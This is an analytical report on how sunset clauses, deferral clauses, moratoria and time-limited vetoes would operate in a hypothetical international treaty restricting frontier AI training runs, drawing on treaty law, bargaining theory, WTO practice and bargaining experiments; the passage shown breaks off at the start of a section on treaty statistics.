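# Time-limited vetoes, deferral periods and sunset clauses in international agreements on frontier AI

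## What the devices are and how they differ

Many international agreements restrict something only for a time. The time limit can cover the whole treaty, a single duty in it, or one state's power to block a step that another state wants to take. Researchers have begun to ask how such limits would work in an agreement on frontier AI, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems of the day. Most proposals deal with the restrictions themselves, and Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that there has been little attention to how such an agreement would loosen or end.

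Suppose state A wants to start a large training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. State B objects because it thinks the run is dangerous. Both belong to a treaty that lets B delay the run for six months. If B does so and the two governments still disagree when the six months end, what happens to the run?

How long B can block A's training run depends on what happens when the six months end. If the block lapses automatically, A's developers can start immediately. If it stays until both states agree to lift it, B can make it indefinite by withholding its agreement. The drafters may also have left open whether B can object twice. In that case, B can file the same objection again, or argue that a small change in A's plans makes this a new run, subject to another six-month block.

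No international agreement that limits frontier training appears to be in force as of December 2026. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but conceded that the political will for it did not yet exist. The United States and China have since agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek translation of a *Foreign Affairs* essay on slowing the AI race, sees little hope for now that the two will accept a binding treaty on the pace of development. Governments tend to sign softer agreements, such as the voluntary France-led safety declaration described in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,'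 what can it do?*

### Five devices

A *sunset clause* ends an agreement, or part of it, on a set date unless the parties renew it. Legislatures also put sunset clauses in statutes. In an AI treaty, the clause might read, "This agreement ends five years after it enters into force, unless all parties agree in writing to extend it."

A *deferral clause* postpones a duty, a decision or a proceeding for a stated period. Postponing a duty is the simpler use: "Each party shall admit inspectors to its large data centres from 1 January 2030." The parties have already agreed on the duty and have only delayed its start. Postponing a decision leaves the substance open: "The parties shall decide by the end of the third year how much computation a single training run may use." This clause obliges the parties to take up the question by the deadline, but it cannot make them settle it.

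A *time-limited veto* is a right of one party to block a decision or activity for a fixed period, after which the block should end. A sample clause might read, "If a party objects to a planned training run, the run may not start for six months." A related device in constitutional law is the suspensive veto. The French constitution of 1791 gave Louis XVI one, which the Legislative Assembly could overcome by passing the bill again in two successive sessions, a process that took four to six years. Ending that veto required new votes, whereas the block in the sample clause ends automatically after six months. Even a weak suspensive veto can change an outcome. In Estonia in 1993, President Lennart Meri obtained amendments to a law on aliens even though a simple majority could have overridden his objection.

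A *moratorium* is an agreed halt to an activity, with or without an end date. Negotiators who cannot agree on an end date can often agree on a review date instead, as in "No party shall allow a training run above the limit, and the parties shall review this prohibition after three years." A review date only commits the parties to meet, though readers easily mistake it for an expiry date.

The table sets the five sample clauses side by side.

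| Device | Who triggers it | How long it lasts | Default at expiry | Renewal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause on the whole agreement | Nobody; the period runs from entry into force | Five years | The restrictions lapse | All parties must agree to extend |
| Postponed duty | Nobody; the date stands in the text | Until 1 January 2030 | The duty begins to apply | A further delay needs an amendment to the treaty |
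| Postponed decision | All parties, by leaving the point open | Up to three years | No limit on computation exists until the parties agree on one | None in the clause; the parties prolong the delay by failing to decide |
| Time-limited veto | One party, by objecting | Six months | The block ends and the run may start | None in the clause; whether a party may object again remains open |
| Moratorium with a review date | All parties, by joining | No end date; review after three years | The halt continues | No renewal needed; all parties must agree to lift the halt |

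The last two columns are easy to confuse. The *default at expiry* is whether the restriction lapses or continues if the period ends without a new agreement. The *renewal rule* is who must agree to extend the period, which may be all parties, a majority, or one party alone. Two treaties can have the same end date and similar renewal rules requiring everyone's agreement, yet produce opposite results because their defaults differ. A single state can end the restriction under the sample sunset clause, or keep it in force under the sample moratorium, by doing nothing.

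An end date does not guarantee that an arrangement will end. Many commercial contracts contain an automatic renewal clause, under which a one-year term, for example, renews for another year unless one side gives notice beforehand, often 30 days. In a treaty with such a clause, either side could still end the arrangement alone by giving notice in time. But if only the blocking state has the power to renew, B in the invented case can extend its six-month veto as often as it likes.

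Drafters can also deliberately reverse a default with a *snapback*, a rule under which lifted sanctions or restrictions return automatically unless a new decision stops them. The states that want them to stay lifted then have to assemble the votes, instead of the states that want them back.

The parties can also use a test instead of a fixed date. Finke calls a test that loosens an agreement's limits once it is met a *relaxation condition*, and one that ends the agreement for good a *termination condition*. An agreement might, for example, raise its ceiling on computation when a council of experts finds that safety research has advanced far enough. This avoids tying the end of a restriction to an arbitrary date, but the problem of month seven remains, because somebody still has to decide whether the test has been met, and B may say that it has not. There is also little precedent. Finke reviewed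 the main nuclear arms treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties, among others, and found none with specific criteria that would void the whole treaty.

### Consensus, majority voting and the veto

The more votes a decision needs, the fewer members it takes to block it. If a body has *n* members, all of them vote, and a proposal needs *q* votes in favour, then *n* − *q* + 1 members can block it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members, so a simple majority would be 84 votes and 83 members could block a proposal. Under a two-thirds rule, 56 members could block it, and under a unanimity rule, any one member could.

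Some bodies explicitly give named states the power to block a decision alone, as the United Nations Security Council does for its five permanent members. *Consensus*, a decision rule under which a proposal passes only if no party objects, implicitly gives every party the same power. Under a footnote to the WTO's founding treaty, a body has decided by consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects. This is slightly looser than unanimity, since a member that stays silent or stays away does not block the decision. But any of the WTO's 166 members has the power of veto, as Van den Bossche (2025), a former chair of its Appellate Body, points out in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*.

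WTO members expected each other to block decisions only when a vital national interest was at stake, but no rule enforces this. In 2024, 126 members asked to add an agreement on investment facilitation to the WTO's rulebook. It would have placed no obligations on anyone outside the group, but India blocked it. According to Van den Bossche, India did so largely because of grievances about other negotiations. Members can block procedural steps too. The United States once blocked the agenda of a meeting that was due to consider Venezuela's request for a dispute panel, so the meeting did not take place and Venezuela did not get its panel.

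The WTO treaty allows a vote when consensus fails, but members have hardly ever held one in 30 years. For most decisions, though not for waivers, the treaty does not fix how long members must seek consensus before voting. According to South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026), procedural rules can add notice periods or send deadlocked matters elsewhere, but they cannot alter the consensus standard itself.

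States have decent reasons to put up with this. Van den Bossche thinks that a minority is unlikely to comply with a majority decision that goes against its vital interests, and that consensus makes decisions more legitimate. Both points would apply with some force to AI, where an agreement would be worth little if one of the leading states ignored it. Majority voting would also make no difference at first in the executive council in the draft by Scher and colleagues, because the council would begin with only two members, the United States and China, and a majority would require both.

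A consensus rule favours whichever state is content with the default. If state A needs the treaty body's approval before it may train a model, state B can withhold approval indefinitely and hardly needs a special six-month veto. If A may train unless the body decides to stop it, A can block that decision. A time-limited veto therefore matters most in the second kind of treaty, where it gives B a power it would otherwise lack. In the first kind, it matters only if its expiry overrides the consensus rule.

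### Training and deployment

*Frontier training* is the training of AI models at or beyond the capability of the best existing ones. Nobody can measure the capability of a model that does not exist yet, so drafters often use computation as a proxy, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. As algorithms and data improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a run that B delays for six months may produce a stronger model than it would have on the original date.

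Deployment means putting a finished model to use. A company can keep the model on its own servers and sell access to it, or it can publish the weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. A treaty could limit training and leave deployment alone. Finke thinks states would probably keep using systems at least as powerful as today's without restriction. Inspectors would then have to tell whether a data centre full of AI chips is training a new model or running an old one.

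Vetoes differ most importantly in what a later decision can still undo. Developers can postpone a training run, or stop it partway and resume from a saved copy. Two companies did something similar in 2026 without a treaty. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, on the company's decision to delay the main training phase of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The developer loses time, which can be a serious loss. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so a six-month veto that held back only American developers would use up most of it.

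A company can fairly easily withdraw access to a model on its servers, though it cannot undo what users have already done with it. Once weights are published, anyone can download and copy them, and no company or treaty body can recall the copies. If a veto over a training run lapses in month seven, the parties have further chances to intervene, because the run takes time and somebody must then decide what to do with the model. Those chances shrink once the run is over, since the finished weights can be stolen. If a veto over publication lapses, the weights could be published on the first day of month seven, and later objections would have no effect.

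### Why a state might accept a limit only for a time

A government that signs a permanent restriction on AI risks being bound by it after its view of AI has changed. Finke argues that states' assessments of the risks and benefits probably change faster for AI than in other fields, so they will want a plausible way out.

General treaty law offers few ways to end or leave a treaty. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can end, or a party can leave it, as the treaty itself provides or with the consent of all the parties. Where a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 rules out unilateral withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Article 62 allows an exit after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis for the parties' consent and the change radically transforms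 what they still have to do. Finke suggests that a state outside the agreement might trigger this article by gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. Relying on this seems doubtful, because the article excludes changes that the parties foresaw, and anyone negotiating an AI treaty now will have foreseen this one.

States usually write exit terms into their treaties. Besides an end date, the common one is a right to withdraw after a *notice period*, the time between a state's announcement that it will leave and the date the treaty stops binding it. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires twelve. For a hesitant government, the advantage of an end date over withdrawal is that no state has to walk out and take the blame.

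Some governments may refuse either version. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has said the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, and a five-year limit would still control it while it was in force.

A time limit also makes the restriction less useful to the states that want it. Finke notes that developers who are confident a limit will end can use the remaining time to prepare for what they will do afterwards. In the invented case, A could use its six months to buy chips and refine its methods, then begin a larger run as soon as the block lifts. B can foresee this, so it has a reason to look for a way to keep the block in place.

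## What bargaining theory predicts about time limits and vetoes

Whether state B keeps its block after six months depends on what it would gain and lose by doing so. The two states weighed gains and losses in the same way when they chose to sign, to sign for a limited time, and to give B a veto. Political scientists and economists have modeled each of these choices. Most of the models include only two governments with fixed aims, so their results describe tendencies and cannot forecast what any particular state will do.

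### Choosing how long a deal should last

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, compares a treaty to what economists call an experience good, something whose value people learn only by using it. In the model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001), two states learn how the gains from their agreement will be divided only while it is running. According to a published summary of the article, *Barbara Koremenos. 2001. Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2011), the model assumes that the states care about the future, dislike risk, and start with the same beliefs, which they revise as results come in. It also assumes that negotiating an agreement and breaking one are both costly, and that a contract covering every contingency would be too costly to write.

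The simplest version has two periods. The states can sign nothing, sign one agreement for both periods, or sign for one period and then renegotiate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each period lasts a year, cooperation yields 10 a year, and each of two states expects 5. Once the treaty is running, one state will get 8 a year and the other 2, with equal chances. A state locked in for two years gets a total of either 16 or 4. If the two renegotiate after the first year and return to equal shares, it gets 13 or 7. The average is 10 either way, but a state that dislikes risk prefers the narrower spread. If its satisfaction rises with the square root of its total, it would give up as much as 0.75 of that total for the chance to renegotiate. If the split were 6 to 4 instead, it would give up only about 0.08.

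Renegotiation helps only if the states can tell what the treaty did. Koremenos calls the other influences on the outcome noise. The more noise there is, the less the states learn from the first period and the better a single long agreement looks. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, adds that states are more willing to limit an agreement's term when they dislike risk more, and less willing when limited terms have a higher cost. She found support for these predictions in a random sample of treaties.

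For AI, these factors favour different term lengths. Nobody knows who would gain most from a limit on training, which is a reason for a short first term. But if one country's developers fell behind during that term, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was the treaty or a rival's better algorithm. A very short term might therefore end before anyone had learned much.

The model also assumes that states renegotiate with new information but the same bargaining power as before. In AI, bargaining power may be what changes most. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state that expects to grow stronger gives something up when it accepts terms that make leaving harder. If A expects to pull ahead, it should want a short term or an easy exit for that reason alone, and B should want the opposite. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (2025) models an agreement that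 either of two sides can quit at any time without penalty. The agreement favours only one side, and neither knows at the outset which, so each has a reason to stay only while it still thinks it may be the one favoured.

### Why a longer deal can take longer to sign

States can usually find several agreements that they would all prefer to no agreement, but they disagree about which is best. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models cooperation in two phases. In the first, two states hold out for different deals until one gives in. In the second, they carry out the chosen deal, and each is tempted to cheat.

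Political scientists had mostly studied the second phase, enforcement. They argued that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future, because a state that cheats today then has more to lose from retaliation. Fearon agrees, but points out that the same concern for the future makes the first phase, bargaining, harder, because a state that expects to live with a deal for decades has more reason to hold out for a good one.

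Let *x* be what a state gets each year from the deal it prefers and *y* what it gets from the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be what the two states lose each year without an agreement, and *r* the rate at which they discount the future. In the equilibria where the states do not settle immediately, the expected delay is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

In Fearon's example, *x* is 1, *y* is 0, both costs are 5 and the discount rate *r* is 10 percent a year. The expected delay is then one year, and the chance of agreement within that year is about 63 percent. If the discount rate is 5 percent instead, the expected delay doubles to two years.

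Fearon extends the result to cooperation that is useful only for a limited time. The shorter that time, the sooner the states agree on average, because they gain less by waiting for a better deal. At a 10 percent discount rate, an extra 1 a year has a present value of 10 if the deal lasts forever, about 3.9 if it lasts five years and about 0.5 if it lasts six months. A and B should therefore argue much less over a six-month veto than over a permanent one.

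Two things weaken this when the time limit is a sunset clause. First, Fearon assumes that the gains from cooperation disappear at the end, as when central banks have finished steadying a currency. When a treaty on AI expires, the dangers it dealt with may still be there, so the parties will have to bargain again. A short term could then replace one long dispute with several shorter ones. Second, if both states know the final day, neither has a reason to cooperate on that day, and therefore neither has a reason to cooperate the day before, and so on back to the start. Fearon gives this problem little weight because small changes to the model remove it, such as making the states unsure when the last period is. A sunset clause fixes the end date, so the states won't have that uncertainty unless they think they will probably renew.

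The historical evidence is suggestive. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. Deadlines the negotiators had set themselves had done little. Fearon also cites a June 1955 memo in which John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. This is a clear case of a state bearing the costs of holding out in the hope that the other side will give in first. Fearon concedes, though, that he has not tested the model extensively. It allows only two possible deals, and some models that allow many compromises predict immediate agreement.

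### What a temporary exit should cost

Many trade agreements contain an *escape clause*, which lets a country temporarily suspend a concession without breaking the agreement. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) ask what a country should have to give up to use one. In their model, two identical countries trade, and in each period a shock changes how hard each country's firms press for protection. Each government knows how much pressure it faces now, but not how much the other faces or what either will face later.

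A government that uses the escape clause pays a penalty, *k*, and returns to full cooperation in the next period. A government that raises its barriers without paying ends the arrangement for good. There is a highest penalty, *K*, that a government would still rather pay than leave. Suppose *K* is 20. What a government does then depends on the penalty and on how much it would gain from breaking the rules in that period:

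| Penalty for escaping | Gain from breaking the rules is 2 | Gain is 8 | Gain is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escapes and returns | Escapes and returns | Escapes and returns |
| 5 | Complies | Escapes and returns | Escapes and returns |
| 25 | Complies | Complies | Leaves for good |

When the penalty is very low, the treaty survives but governments use the escape clause constantly. When the penalty is above *K*, governments comply until a bad enough shock arrives, and then the treaty collapses. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that negotiators should set the penalty between these two levels. A government will then pay without being forced to, because paying shows that it intends to return to compliance. The treaty body only has to tell the other members whether the government paid.

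B's veto over A's training run resembles an escape clause in that it lets one state temporarily interrupt the treaty's normal operation. If B loses nothing by using the veto, it has little reason not to veto every run. The treaty could require B to compensate A for each veto, or give B a fixed number of vetoes to use.

Penalties for using an escape clause also encourage governments to find ways around it. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the predecessor of the WTO, a country that used the main escape clause owed its trading partners compensation or faced retaliation. Countries invoked it 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They invoked the less burdensome rules against dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices) more than 2,000 times after 1970. They also pressed exporters into "voluntary" limits on their sales. In the Uruguay Round, which created the WTO, negotiators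 banned these limits and exempted users of the escape clause from retaliation for the first three years, so that governments would return to using it.

Rosendorff and Milner note that arms control treaties seldom have escape clauses, perhaps because fewer domestic groups pressure governments over them. An AI treaty would probably be more like a trade treaty in this respect, because it would restrain some very large companies. They also think that sunset clauses and planned renegotiation are more burdensome than escape clauses and therefore rarer. The claim that they are rarer looks doubtful, because Koremenos found in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) that most agreements in her sample had a limited term.

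### What holds if nothing passes

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) presents a model of school budgets that also applies well to vetoes. An official proposes a budget, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fixed fallback level called the reversion.

Suppose the voter in the middle would like the district to spend 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback after a "no" vote is 0, she will accept anything up to 200, because 200 is as far from 100 as 0 is. An official who wants the largest possible budget will therefore propose 200. If the fallback is 80, he can get at most 120, even though the voters want the same thing as before.

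Oregon school districts used to fall back to very little money, often none, when voters rejected a levy. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this change sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. This is better evidence than most bargaining models have, though it comes from local elections, not negotiations between governments.

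The same reasoning applies to A's training run. Suppose the permitted size of the run can be anything from 0 to 10, and A wants 10 while B prefers 2. If the block continues after six months, nothing is permitted until they agree. B will then accept any size up to 4, since 4 is as far from 2 as 0 is, and A will accept anything above 0. They end up at 4 if A makes the proposal and at 2 if B does. If the block lapses, A can train at 10 and has no reason to accept less. The drafters' choice of which state may make proposals therefore moves the outcome only between 2 and 4, while their choice of default at expiry determines whether the outcome is in that range or at 10.

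The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) defines a *veto player* as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is required to change the status quo. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart, and as the members of a collective veto player, such as a political party, agree more closely among themselves. Under a consensus rule, every party to a treaty is a veto player. The European Union had 25 of them when its governments tried to reform its founding rules. König and Finke (2007) describe the resulting text as modest, keeping as many provisions as it changed, and French and Dutch voters still rejected it.

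Tsebelis's theory implies that whatever rule already holds will be hard to change, whether it restricts AI or permits it. The default therefore matters more as states join an AI treaty that needs everyone's agreement, because each new member can block changes to the default.

### A simple calculation for the day the time runs out

Let B gain *g* a month from blocking A's run and lose *c* a month through damage to its reputation and retaliation by A. While the treaty authorises the block, B loses nothing more. Once the authorisation ends, B must use means outside the treaty, such as withholding chips or threatening sanctions, and loses a further *p* a month by doing so.

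B's net monthly gain from going on is *g* − *c* if the restriction continues by default and *g* − *c* − *p* if it lapses. With *g* = 5, *c* = 2 and *p* = 4, B gains 3 a month in the first case, so it goes on. In the second case it would lose 1 a month, so it stops.

A lapse changes what B does only when *g* lies between *c* and *c* + *p*, or between 2 and 6 in this example. B would have stopped blocking anyway if *g* were lower, and would keep blocking regardless of the treaty's terms if it were higher.

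| Case | *g* | *c* | *p* | Net if it continues | Net if it lapses | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 | Stops only after a lapse |
| The block is worth more | 7 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Goes on either way |
| Outside means are cheap | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Goes on either way |
| A hardly retaliates | 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 | Goes on either way |
| A retaliates strongly | 5 | 6 | 4 | −1 | −5 | Stops either way |

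The third case is probably the most worrying for a drafter. If B already controls something A needs, such as a component for making chips, *p* may be small before anyone signs. Loose wording can make it smaller still. If B may object again to a slightly altered run, B can renew a lapsed block just by filing a new objection. Drafters can raise *p* directly by forbidding the substitutes, as the Uruguay Round negotiators did with voluntary export limits.

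The calculation leaves out one-time costs. Suppose the outside means cost 20 to set up and 2 a month to run. B then nets 1 a month and needs twenty months to recover the setup cost, which is a long time to hold up one training run. B would set them up only if it expected to use them again. The calculation also holds *c* constant, although B's reputation would probably suffer more from a block it had promised to end than from one the treaty still allowed. That would make a lapse somewhat more effective than the table suggests.

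The default also affects how much B can charge for lifting the block early. Suppose the delay costs A 6 a month. If the block continues by default, A would pay up to 6 a month to have it lifted and B would accept no less than 3, so they can strike a deal in which A pays B. If the block lapses by default, B's threat to continue it is not credible at the starting values, and A need not pay after month six. When the treaty is drafted, B therefore has a reason to push for a block that continues by default, even if it does not want to stop A's runs permanently.

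### Other reasons to keep blocking

So far *g* has stood for the direct benefit of keeping A from training. A state may also block one issue to win concessions on another, as India did at the WTO when it blocked the investment agreement largely over other grievances. If there is a one-in-ten chance each month that A will concede something worth 30 to B, the block is worth 3 more a month. That raises *g* from 5 to 8, and B keeps blocking even after a lapse. Such blocking can be hard to recognise, because B will still describe its objection as a worry about the training run.

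B may also want to hide its *reservation point*, the worst terms it would still accept. In a second version of Fearon's model, each state knows how much it loses each year without an agreement but can only guess at the other's loss, which lies between 1 and 2 a year. The states that lose least from delay hold out longest. Under Fearon's formula, with a 10 percent discount rate, a state that loses 1.9 a year gives in after about half a year, one that loses 1.5 after about four years, and one that loses 1.1 after about seventeen. If B stops as soon as its six months end, A may conclude that B was losing a lot from the delay and offer it less in the next dispute. A state can therefore hold out past the deadline just to look patient.

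Some groups inside B may profit from the block even if the country does not. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, governments care about consumers but also give weight to firms' profits, because firms provide political support. Suppose the delay earns B's AI companies 4 a month, while the businesses and consumers who would have used A's model lose 5. The country loses 1 a month, but a government that counts the companies' profits double sees a gain of 3. The companies can also use the six months to organise and press for an extension, whereas future users of a model that does not exist yet are unlikely to lobby for it.

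Precedent gives B another reason not to let this block end on time, since other states may then expect it to do the same in every later dispute. Suppose B expects ten more disputes and thinks that yielding now would lose it 2 in each. It would then accept a loss of 1 a month for up to twenty months, provided it thought A would give up within that time. A clause stating that the end of one block does not prejudice later ones might reduce this fear but would not remove it, because other governments will draw their own conclusions.

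A may also be unable to offer any deal that B would accept. Fearon distinguishes ordinary haggling from cases where one state fears that the other will use its gains from an agreement to threaten or coerce it later. He treats the second as a commitment problem. A might sincerely promise not to use a stronger model against B, but it cannot bind its future governments to that promise. Fearon found little evidence of such fears in the trade disputes he reviewed, but they seem more plausible for frontier AI, where both governments expect military uses.

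### Would cautious states refuse to sign?

One objection is that a lapse by default does not solve the problem in practice. If B knows that its protection will end after six months, it may refuse to join, and then there is no treaty.

This reply has little historical support, at least for states that worry about being bound themselves. Neither the first American draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in 1965, nor the first Soviet draft, in 1967, had an end date. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, America's European allies insisted on a limit of 25 years because they feared for their security and their economies. The United States was itself the reluctant party in the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and steady the price, against American free-market principles. Koremenos thinks it quite likely that the United States would have stayed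 out if the agreement had been indefinite. The exporters needed an end date too, because Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large quotas while African producers expected to grow. Both groups could accept the first quotas because they would be renegotiated, and Brazil's share later fell from 39.2 percent in 1962 to 30.8 percent in 1983.

Rosendorff and Milner reach a similar conclusion with a theoretical model. When governments can escape an obligation temporarily, the initial division of gains matters less, so they bargain less hard over it. But the two countries in their model are identical, and neither can foresee which of them will need the escape. States negotiating over AI would know fairly well which of them were likely to train the largest models and which were likely to object.

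B is cautious in another way, because it worries about what A will do when the restriction ends. A lapse does make the treaty worth less to B, but whether B should refuse it depends on what B would have without it. Without a treaty, at the starting values, B would not block A's run, because it would lose 1 a month by blocking. With a six-month veto, B gains 3 a month, or 18 in total. It should sign unless it loses more than 18 over the same period from the treaty's other duties, such as admitting inspectors.

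If the drafters make the block continue by default to win B's support, they may lose A's. A loses 36 from a six-month delay, and 360 over five years if B never lifts the block. A would need to expect very large benefits from the rest of the treaty to accept that risk.

*International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* finds that the best level of initial cooperation falls when a state may later leave. Similarly, a treaty that all states can sign because it soon ends may require little of them. Agreements of limited duration can still be demanding. Koremenos argues that the coffee agreements, each of limited duration, required more of the United States than the indefinite convention against racial discrimination did. But the risk of weak commitments is a reason not to shorten an AI treaty's duration merely to gain signatures.

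Drafters who need B's signature can instead keep the lapse and lengthen the veto. A twelve-month veto is worth 36 to B, enough to outweigh duties that would have kept B out of the agreement if the veto lasted six months. A's loss also doubles, to 72, but A still knows when the veto will end.

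## What experiments and treaty statistics show

Bargaining models show what two calculating governments would do under assumed numerical values. Researchers have checked parts of the theory with laboratory experiments and treaty collections. In the laboratory, they can give one group a veto and withhold it from another, then trace differences in behaviour to the rule. But the bargainers are mostly students dividing small sums. Treaty collections record what governments agreed to, but governments choose their clauses for reasons that also affect how the treaty turns out.

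### Agreements just before the deadline

People who have a fixed time to bargain often agree only as it runs out. In 1988, Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker reported this pattern in laboratory negotiations. The clustering of agreements near the deadline changed much less than other features of the outcome when the bargaining problem changed. Outside the laboratory, unions and employers tend to settle just before the old contract expires. In one sample of lawsuits, described by Williams in 1983, 70 percent of cases settled in the last 30 days before the trial, and 13 percent on the day of the trial.

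One explanation is that waiting carries no penalty and whoever makes the last offer has an advantage. Suppose two people have ten minutes to divide £20 and get nothing if they fail. If one makes an offer with a second to go, the other must accept it or get nothing, so even £5 is worth taking. Both therefore wait, hoping to make the last offer, and sometimes they run out of time.

Talks on renewing a treaty with a sunset clause are a lot like this. If two states want the treaty to continue but disagree about the new terms, neither loses much by waiting, because the old terms apply until the final day. Drafters should expect such talks to finish late, and a treaty to lapse occasionally even though every party wanted to keep it.

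A six-month veto over a training run is different because the two states are bargaining over the gain from lifting the block early, which shrinks each month and is gone by the last day. If the block lapses on that day, B has to make its deal earlier or not at all. If the block continues by default, the end of the sixth month changes nothing for either state, so there is no reason to expect deals to cluster around it.

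### What a veto does to bargaining

Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, asked 48 Oxford students to divide £20 in groups of three. Half the sessions used majority rule and half required unanimity. Each student proposed a division, all three voted on every proposal, and the software picked one proposal at random whose vote would count. If that proposal failed, the sum shrank by 10 percent and the group tried again. The students played 15 games for money, in new groups each time, and the experimenters paid them for one game picked at random.

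Standard theory predicts that the first proposal passes under both majority rule and unanimity. If it fails, £18 is left, and each player can expect a third of that on average, or £6. A player should therefore accept £6, which is 30 percent of the original sum. Under majority rule the proposer needs only one other vote, so he should offer £6 to one player and nothing to the other, and keep £14. Under unanimity he has to offer £6 to both and keeps £8.

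| First-round result | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that passed | 87% | 70% |
| Votes against offers at the predicted minimum, about 30% | 48% | 64% |
| Votes against lower offers | 92% | 100% |

A failed round destroys £2, so at these pass rates the average first-round loss is 26 pence under majority rule and 60 pence under unanimity.

Proposals would fail more often under unanimity even if nobody behaved differently, because two other people have to agree instead of one. So Miller and Vanberg also compared how individuals voted on similar offers. When the offer was at or below the predicted minimum, students were more likely to reject it if they had a veto. Miller and Vanberg found no difference between the rules for better offers.

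Their explanation is that rejecting an offer is risky under majority rule, since the next proposer may leave you out. Students quickly learned to leave each other out, and in the last ten games, 78 percent of majority-rule proposals gave one player nothing. Holding out for more is safer under unanimity because nobody can leave you out.

Players who held out gained slightly on average. In 22 cases under unanimity, a player voted against a proposal that then counted. These players were offered an average of 28 percent of £20 (£5.60) in the rejected proposals and 32 percent of £18 (£5.76) in the next round. The average holdout gained 16 pence, while the group had £2 less to divide. Twenty-two cases are too few to trust the exact figures, but they illustrate how a veto can be worth using even when it destroys far more than its user gains.

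Unanimity also protected individual players from being left out. Nearly every proposal under that rule gave each player at least 30 percent, whereas a player excluded under majority rule could go home with only the £4 participation fee. Small states have the same reason to like consensus, since a majority cannot then reach a deal that excludes them.

In these games, either every player had a veto or none did. A 2010 experiment by Kagel and colleagues is closer to state B's case, because only one of the three players had a veto. Miller and Vanberg report that this player got a larger share, whether proposing or responding, and that groups with a veto player took longer to agree.

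Later experiments varied group size and communication. Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules. The extra delay from unanimity was no worse in larger groups, though they had expected it to be. *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* describes an experiment in which players could talk before each proposal, but every second of talk raised the chance that the game would end without a deal. Groups that needed unanimity talked for longer.

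### From students to governments

The students earned £10.30 on average for about an hour, including the £4 fee. A government deciding whether to let a rival train a more powerful AI model has far more at stake, and nobody knows whether the 17-point gap in pass rates would grow or shrink at higher stakes. The evidence for the gap within the experiment is also only moderately strong. There were four sessions of 12 people, and Miller and Vanberg acknowledge that their main test may overstate the gap's statistical significance because it treats votes by the same people as independent.

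The students also had no reputations to protect, since they changed groups after every game. A state that blocks a training run will face the same rival again. This may make it less willing to block, because the rival can retaliate, or more willing, because it wants to look patient in the next dispute. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

The direction of the result probably carries over to any treaty body that decides by consensus. People held out more when nobody could make a deal without them, and that reason for holding out does not depend on the size of the sum or on who is bargaining.

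None of these experiments gave a player a veto that expired, so they provide no direct evidence about month seven, when B must decide whether to keep blocking by other means.

They also treat delay as pure waste, which doesn't fit AI well. B wants a delay because it thinks safety research or its own preparations will improve the later decision. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* considers cases in which the amount to be divided may grow. Waiting can then be the right choice, and the paper cites a theoretical result by Eraslan and Merlo that majorities tend to settle too early. If delay makes training safer, some of the time lost to a veto is useful.

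### How many treaties have a way out

The best counts of treaty clauses come from the Continent of International Law (COIL), Koremenos's random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series. The agreements cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. They date from 1925 to 2004, and more than two-thirds are from 1970 to 1999.

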